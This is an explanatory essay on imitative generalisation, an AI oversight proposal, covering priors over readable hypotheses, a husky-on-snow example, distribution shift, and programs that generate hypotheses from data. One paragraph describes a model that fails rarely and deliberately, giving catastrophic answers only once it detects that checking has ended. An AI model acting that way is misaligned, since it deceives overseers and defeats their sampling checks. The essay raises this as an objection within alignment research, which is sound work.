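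The line therefore stays in Z if people thought it more likely than about 1 in 30,000 before they saw the data. A pharmacologist who knows that drug A strains the liver might say 1 in 1,000. Someone who knows only that M and A are one of a million pairs might say 1 in a million, and the system would leave the line out. The prior serves the same purpose as a correction for multiple tests but doesn't require a log of what the model tried. However, people have to state the prior before they hear about the excess.

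The calculation also requires the model to imitate people's predictions very accurately. The new line changes each carrier's predicted risk by only 0.08 percentage points, so an imitation error of 0.1 percentage points could reverse the result.

Once the imitating models are fixed, anyone with access to the records can recalculate the total. Proving cryptographically that the total is correct would be much harder. Liang and colleagues estimated that a proof for one short text would take 131 seconds. At that rate, a proof covering 200 million records would take more than 800 years on one machine.

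Barnes told Filan that the main advantage over debate alone is efficiency. The system goes through the training data once, instead of every time debaters disagree about a hunch, and later debates can end with a quotation from Z.

### Huskies on snow

In Barnes's example, people have to label photographs of dogs by breed. They know what dogs look like but not the breeds, and they have no reference books. They have a labelled collection in which every husky happens to stand on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs stand on grass.

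"A large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "any dog in a picture with a lot of snow" describe the huskies in the collection equally well. People have reason to prefer the first description even if they have never heard of huskies, but nothing in particular would lead an ordinary neural network to learn it instead of the second.

The table uses invented numbers for a collection of 1,000 photographs. People who follow either description give the correct label a 98% probability on every photograph.

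| | Wolf-like dog | Snow in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility before seeing the data | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Log prior | −6.9 | −20.7 |
| Log probability of the 1,000 labels | −20.2 | −20.2 |
| Total | −27.1 | −40.9 |
| Huskies on snow, from the same collection | Finds all | Finds all |
| Huskies on grass | Finds all | Finds none |

The wolf description has the higher total only because people find it more plausible. The system then gives that description to people who label a sample of the new photographs, and they recognise the huskies on grass.

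This works less well if the snow rule fits the data slightly better. If whoever labelled the collection sometimes mistook other dogs on snow for huskies, the snow rule would reproduce those mistakes. If it raised the probability of the recorded label from 98% to 99% on each photograph, it would gain about 0.01 in log probability per photograph and overtake the wolf description after about 1,360 photographs. With billions of records, even a tiny advantage in fit can outweigh a strong prior, because every record adds to the sum and people's prior is counted only once.

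The search could still find a third description that correctly says what a husky looks like and adds that the labellers made mistakes with dogs on snow. That description would fit the labels well and people would find it believable, but the search might not find it.

### What a held-out test certifies

Machine learning researchers usually test a model on held-out data, which they set aside before training. If a rule makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen held-out photographs, an overseer can be 95% confident that it is wrong about fewer than one in 1,000 photographs from the same collection.

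Both descriptions of a husky would pass, because every held-out husky is on snow too. The guarantee covers only the collection the held-out photographs were randomly drawn from. A husky on grass had no chance of being drawn, so testing on a million held-out photographs would reveal nothing about it. Researchers call it a distribution shift when the data a model is used on differs in this way from the data it learned from.

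The drug warning could depend on something like the snow. Suppose only specialist hospitals test patients for M, and they also examine livers more often, so they record mild injuries that other hospitals miss. Known carriers would then have more recorded injuries partly because of where they were treated. A model could learn the warning from this pattern and predict injuries among held-out patients very well, but the warning could be false in a country that tests every newborn for M.

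The overseer could not detect the problem from a high accuracy score, but might from a readable Z that included the line "specialist hospitals record more liver injuries". The overseer could then ask the network to compare carriers and non-carriers within the same kind of hospital.

In the last step of imitative generalisation, people answer a random sample of the new questions and the model answers the rest. An overseer can therefore check a further random sample to measure how closely the model imitates people who believe Z. Generalising from the old data to the new still depends on whether people were right to find Z plausible. If they had accepted the snow rule, the model could imitate them perfectly and still miss every husky on grass.

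### When the text is too long to read

Some knowledge would take an enormous amount of text to write down. Barnes points out that a description of everything a vision model knows about images would be very long, and that it is even less clear how to explain protein folding in words. In a December 2021 interview on AXRP, Christiano said that in general "you're completely screwed if that manual is in text".

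He gave the example of a network that stores a simulation of atoms in a billion numbers. Someone reading one number per second would need about 32 years to read them all, and would then know where the atoms were but not where the people were. Skills are also hard to summarize. An image model might have learned that a certain kind of curve often belongs to a book, and such knowledge takes up far more room in words than in the network.

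Christiano originally proposed letting another model represent Z, so that nobody has to write it all out. The model would, for example, supply word number five million if asked. He preferred to structure Z as a tree, in which a short summary expands into more detailed parts, and those expand in turn until each piece is simple enough for a person to read. Two models would debate what to predict about a record if everything in Z were true, and quote the relevant passages to the judge.

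This is fairly promising for a single prediction. Someone looking at a photograph of a wolf-like dog needs only the few passages about such dogs. But the scheme assumes that debate can reliably bring out the right passages, so obfuscated arguments are a problem here too. It also assumes that people can judge the plausibility of all of Z from small pieces, which is harder.

A judge who sees only two statements at a time cannot tell a consistent set from an impossible one. For example, three statements could describe the roll of a fair four-sided die. The first two are "it is 1 or 2" and "it is 1 or 3", and the third is either "it is 2 or 3" or "it is 1 or 4". With either choice, each statement has a probability of one half, and each pair is true together a quarter of the time. But with "2 or 3" the three statements can never all be true, whereas with "1 or 4" they are all true a quarter of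 the time.

Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger studied this problem in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022). Irving argued that a long Z may not divide cleanly into largely unrelated groups of statements that could be judged separately, because a model's statements can shade gradually from one subject into another. He suggested looking for conditions under which judging small groups would be enough, or under which every misleading argument from small groups has a simple rebuttal.

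The very short Z "believe whatever this neural network outputs" also fits the data extremely well. Barnes explained to Filan that this Z would leave the overseer still having to trust the network, so people have to give it a low prior. The search then has to find a readable alternative that fits nearly as well.

A compromise is to let Z be a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. In Barnes's post, a note might describe neuron 327 as a dog-ear detector. A blind person could then classify photographs by running the network and reading which detectors responded, without a written procedure for finding edges in a grid of pixels. But the notes could be false. If someone labelled a snow detector "husky detector", the predictions on the training photographs would be just as good, so people would have to notice that the supposed husky detector takes no input from the detectors for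 ears, fur or tails.

Christiano later moved towards this version. In the discussion under his 2020 post, he said he expected Z to be about as large as the network's weights and to reflect the network's structure. If so, researchers would have to solve much of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, before a readable summary could stand in for the data.

### Priors, searches and rare failures

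A commenter on Barnes's post objected that people are bad at assigning priors even to simple statements, which is the main reason we need science. The commenter also had no idea how anyone could assign a prior to a large collection of interacting claims. Even if Z contains 1,000 independent statements that are each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.004%.

Barnes replied that people only have to say whether a change makes Z more or less plausible, not produce that number, and that AI assistants can help them. She also argued that no better prior is available, since people who trusted the neural network's implicit prior more than their own could choose to adopt it. In her view, science mostly improves the other half of the formula, by collecting data and measuring how well theories fit. She was unsure how serious an obstacle the size of Z would be in practice.

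These replies seem adequate for huskies, where one description is absurd. They are weaker for the drug warning, because the verdict depends on whether people would say 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and experts could easily disagree by that much.

The search may also take far more compute than ordinary training. Ordinary training uses gradients to adjust a neural network in small steps, but the search can't adjust words this way because there is nothing halfway between "snow" and "fur". The system also has to learn how people would respond to each new version of Z while the search is still changing it.

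Christiano suggested having people propose hypotheses and edits, training a model to imitate their proposals, and searching among that model's internal representations, where gradients exist. A model that imitates people's predictions would need to be accurate only for texts close to the current Z. In 2020 he was relatively optimistic that researchers could solve these engineering problems if they were solvable at all. The cost matters because a developer who finds the method too expensive can train an ordinary network on the same data instead.

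Another objection is that a model could fail rarely and on purpose. Suppose people check 10,000 of a model's answers, and it then gives 100,000 more that nobody checks. If the model picks answers at random to make catastrophic, with a 1 in 100,000 chance for each, there is only about a 10% chance that the checked answers include a catastrophic one, but a 63% chance that the unchecked answers do. A model that can tell when the checking has ended could avoid detection more reliably by giving catastrophic answers only after that.

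Christiano accepted this. His method limits only how bad the answers are on average, and he would leave rare failures to other techniques. One example is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model on them. He argued that such techniques need a way to recognise a bad answer, and that imitative generalisation is meant to provide one.

### Programs that write hypotheses about data

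Barnes called imitative generalisation more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Researchers have since built programs that carry out part of that proposal by going through a large dataset, proposing readable statements about it, and testing each statement against the records.

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, introduced one called HypotheSAEs. It looks for features of a text that predict some outcome, such as how many people click on a headline:

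1. An existing model turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers, called an embedding. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each embedding with only a few active features, learns features that often match ideas people recognise.
2. A regression selects the features that best predict the outcome.
3. A language model compares texts that activate a feature strongly with texts that don't, and describes the difference in words.

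The program generated hypotheses such as that headlines expressing surprise or shock get more clicks, and that headlines asking the reader a question get fewer. The researchers also tested it on speeches in the US Congress, with the speaker's party as the outcome, and on restaurant reviews, with the rating as the outcome. Across the three datasets, 45 of its 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for each of three other methods. The program was also more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods that use language models throughout, because one pass through the autoencoder measures every feature of a text.

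Putting a feature into words can lose some of its predictive power. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on the loss. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts that have a feature and texts that don't. Then

S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ

The gap δ measures how badly the description matches the feature. Its numerator is 1 minus the smaller of two shares: the share of texts with the feature that fit the description, and the share of texts fitting the description that have the feature. Its denominator is the share of all texts that lack the feature or the share that don't fit the description, whichever is smaller. Suppose a feature appears in 5% of texts and shifts the outcome by 20 percentage points. If the two shares in the numerator are 90% and 95%, δ is about 0.105, and fitting the description is guaranteed to shift the outcome by at least 9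 points.

This guarantee is almost useless for the drug warning. The shift there is only 0.08 percentage points, so the formula guarantees that some of it will remain only if the description matches its feature more than 99.9% of the time. "Carries M and takes drug A" could be that accurate if both facts were recorded in coded fields, but a phrase such as "shows signs of poor liver health" in doctors' notes could not.

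HypotheSAEs covers only half of Christiano's formula. It selects features for how well they predict and has no step in which people judge plausibility, so it would report that snow predicts huskies. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Researchers name the suspected confounders in advance, and the program accounts for them when it selects features. On speeches in Congress and transcripts of mathematics lessons, experts rated the hypotheses from this method as more useful than those that only the ordinary method found. Researchers still have to suspect a confounder, such as the snow, before the method can account for it.

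A simpler approach is to show a language model a large sample of the data and ask what it notices, but this can miss a lot. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared ways of describing how AI agents' behaviour changed during training. Of the hypotheses from a language model's summaries, 21% were both interpretable and useful for prediction, compared with 45% for single autoencoder features and 90% for groups of related features. The summaries picked up broad trends, such as alliances against Germany in the agents' game, while the autoencoder found details like ultimatums and self-correction.

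In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) had a language model compare two items at a time, describe how they differed, and identify which had more of each quality. A statistical model then combined the answers into a score for every item on every quality. It also estimated the language model's biases, such as favoring whichever item came first, so that these would not distort the scores.

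The researchers tested the method on 200 artificial cover letters for a software job, with planted features such as years of experience and the number of programming languages. It recovered all of them, while a model asked to read the whole set missed some and merged others. On real arguments from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, the readable features were about as accurate as established methods at predicting which arguments were persuasive.

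That result suggests that readable features need not reduce accuracy much when a person could notice the pattern in a pair of texts. The drug warning is different, because two patient files side by side show nothing unusual. Scale is also a problem, because 200 million records, at ten comparisons each, would take a billion calls to a language model. Researchers can find the features in a small subset and then score every record separately, but that subset may contain almost no injured carriers.

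If the warning is a learned statistic, there may be no dataset to run such a program on, and the overseer might want a description of the model's internal state instead. Natural language autoencoders try to produce one by having one copy of the model turn an internal state into text and another copy rebuild the state from the text alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a text can pass this test without explaining anything, because the second copy needs only enough information to identify the state. Mentioning M and liver injury could be enough, even if nothing in the text explains why the model links them.

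If people are the readers, as Christiano proposed, the summary can't be in a code that only another network could understand. It still might not explain the data, since "patients of hospital 17 have more liver injuries" could help people predict the records without telling them why those patients have more injuries.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model queried clinical prediction models without access to their internals and proposed readable hypotheses about the relationships they had learned. Of the 601 hypotheses that were not on a list of known relationships, 68 (11%) held in patients who joined later. The researchers also checked each hypothesis against the original training data. Of the 103 that passed, 34 (33%) held in later patients. The check tripled the success rate but rejected half of the hypotheses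 that held in later patients.

The language model had also given each relationship a probability of being true, much like the prior in Christiano's formula. When one relationship that held was paired with one that didn't, the model gave the higher probability to the one that held about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human experts might do better, but the study suggests that plausibility alone is a weak filter for hypotheses that aren't obviously absurd.
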